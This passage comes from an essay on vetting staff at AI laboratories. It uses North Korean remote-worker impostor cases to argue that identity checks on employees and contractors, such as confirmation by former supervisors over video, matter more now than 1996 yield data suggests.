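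Birth and education records yielded no undisclosed information in the 1996 study, so anyone who judged sources only by yield would drop both. Since then, North Korea has sent thousands of technology workers to look for remote jobs under false identities, and well-known companies have hired some of them. Critics could reasonably argue that dropping sources this way would remove the checks employers now need most.

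In July 2025 a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to more than eight years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept the companies' laptops at her home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. The Justice Department said the scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in over $17 million. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, wrote in December 2025 that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024.

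The 1996 sample could hardly have included anyone like this. Applicants for clearances gave their fingerprints and met an investigator in person, and employers rarely hired people they had never met. A source that yielded nothing then may yield a good deal when applicants interview remotely, work remotely and have their laptops shipped to them.

The objection is correct about the purpose of these checks, but the 1996 methods wouldn't be much help against the most careful impostors. KnowBe4, a company that trains employees in computer security, reported in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. The man went through four video interviews, and his background check came back clean because he was using the stolen identity of a real American. Checking for a birth certificate wouldn't have exposed him, because the American had a genuine one. Software on his company laptop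 detected him when he began loading malware.

Checks against a university's or an employer's records work best when the applicant has invented a history. If he claims a degree from a university that has no record of him, one request to the registrar will show that the claim is false. But if he has taken over a real graduate's name, the registrar will confirm the degree, and the laboratory then has to find out whether the applicant is the person in the records.

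An AI laboratory can check that an applicant is who he claims to be by meeting him in person and comparing his face with his identity document. American employers must examine identity documents when somebody starts work, but many are now allowed to do so by live video, which makes forgeries harder to spot. The laboratory can also call former employers using phone numbers it finds itself, and ask a former supervisor to join a short video call and confirm that the applicant is the person who worked there. This is harder for an impostor to fake than a reference from a phone number on his CV, which an accomplice could answer.

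An interview with a former supervisor therefore has a second purpose, confirming the applicant's identity, which the 1996 yields don't reflect. Confirming identity isn't a reason to interview neighbours or check old leases. A laboratory needs to know where its laptop is going, but it can require the new employee to collect it at an office.

The people with the most sensitive access may be the least likely to be remote impostors. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require them to work inside secure buildings, which someone secretly living in another country could not do. Contractors and support staff are a bigger worry, because they often work remotely and a laboratory may leave their vetting to another company. INSA's *Safeguarding National Security by Strengthening Identity Verification Procedures* (2026) warns that private companies have no equivalent to the government's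 rules for confirming identity.

A laboratory that confirms the identity of every employee but none of its contractors leaves an impostor an easier way in, and a contractor's access can matter a great deal. According to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given to an outside contractor. Nothing in that account suggests that the contractor had used a false identity, and better vetting might not have prevented the incident.
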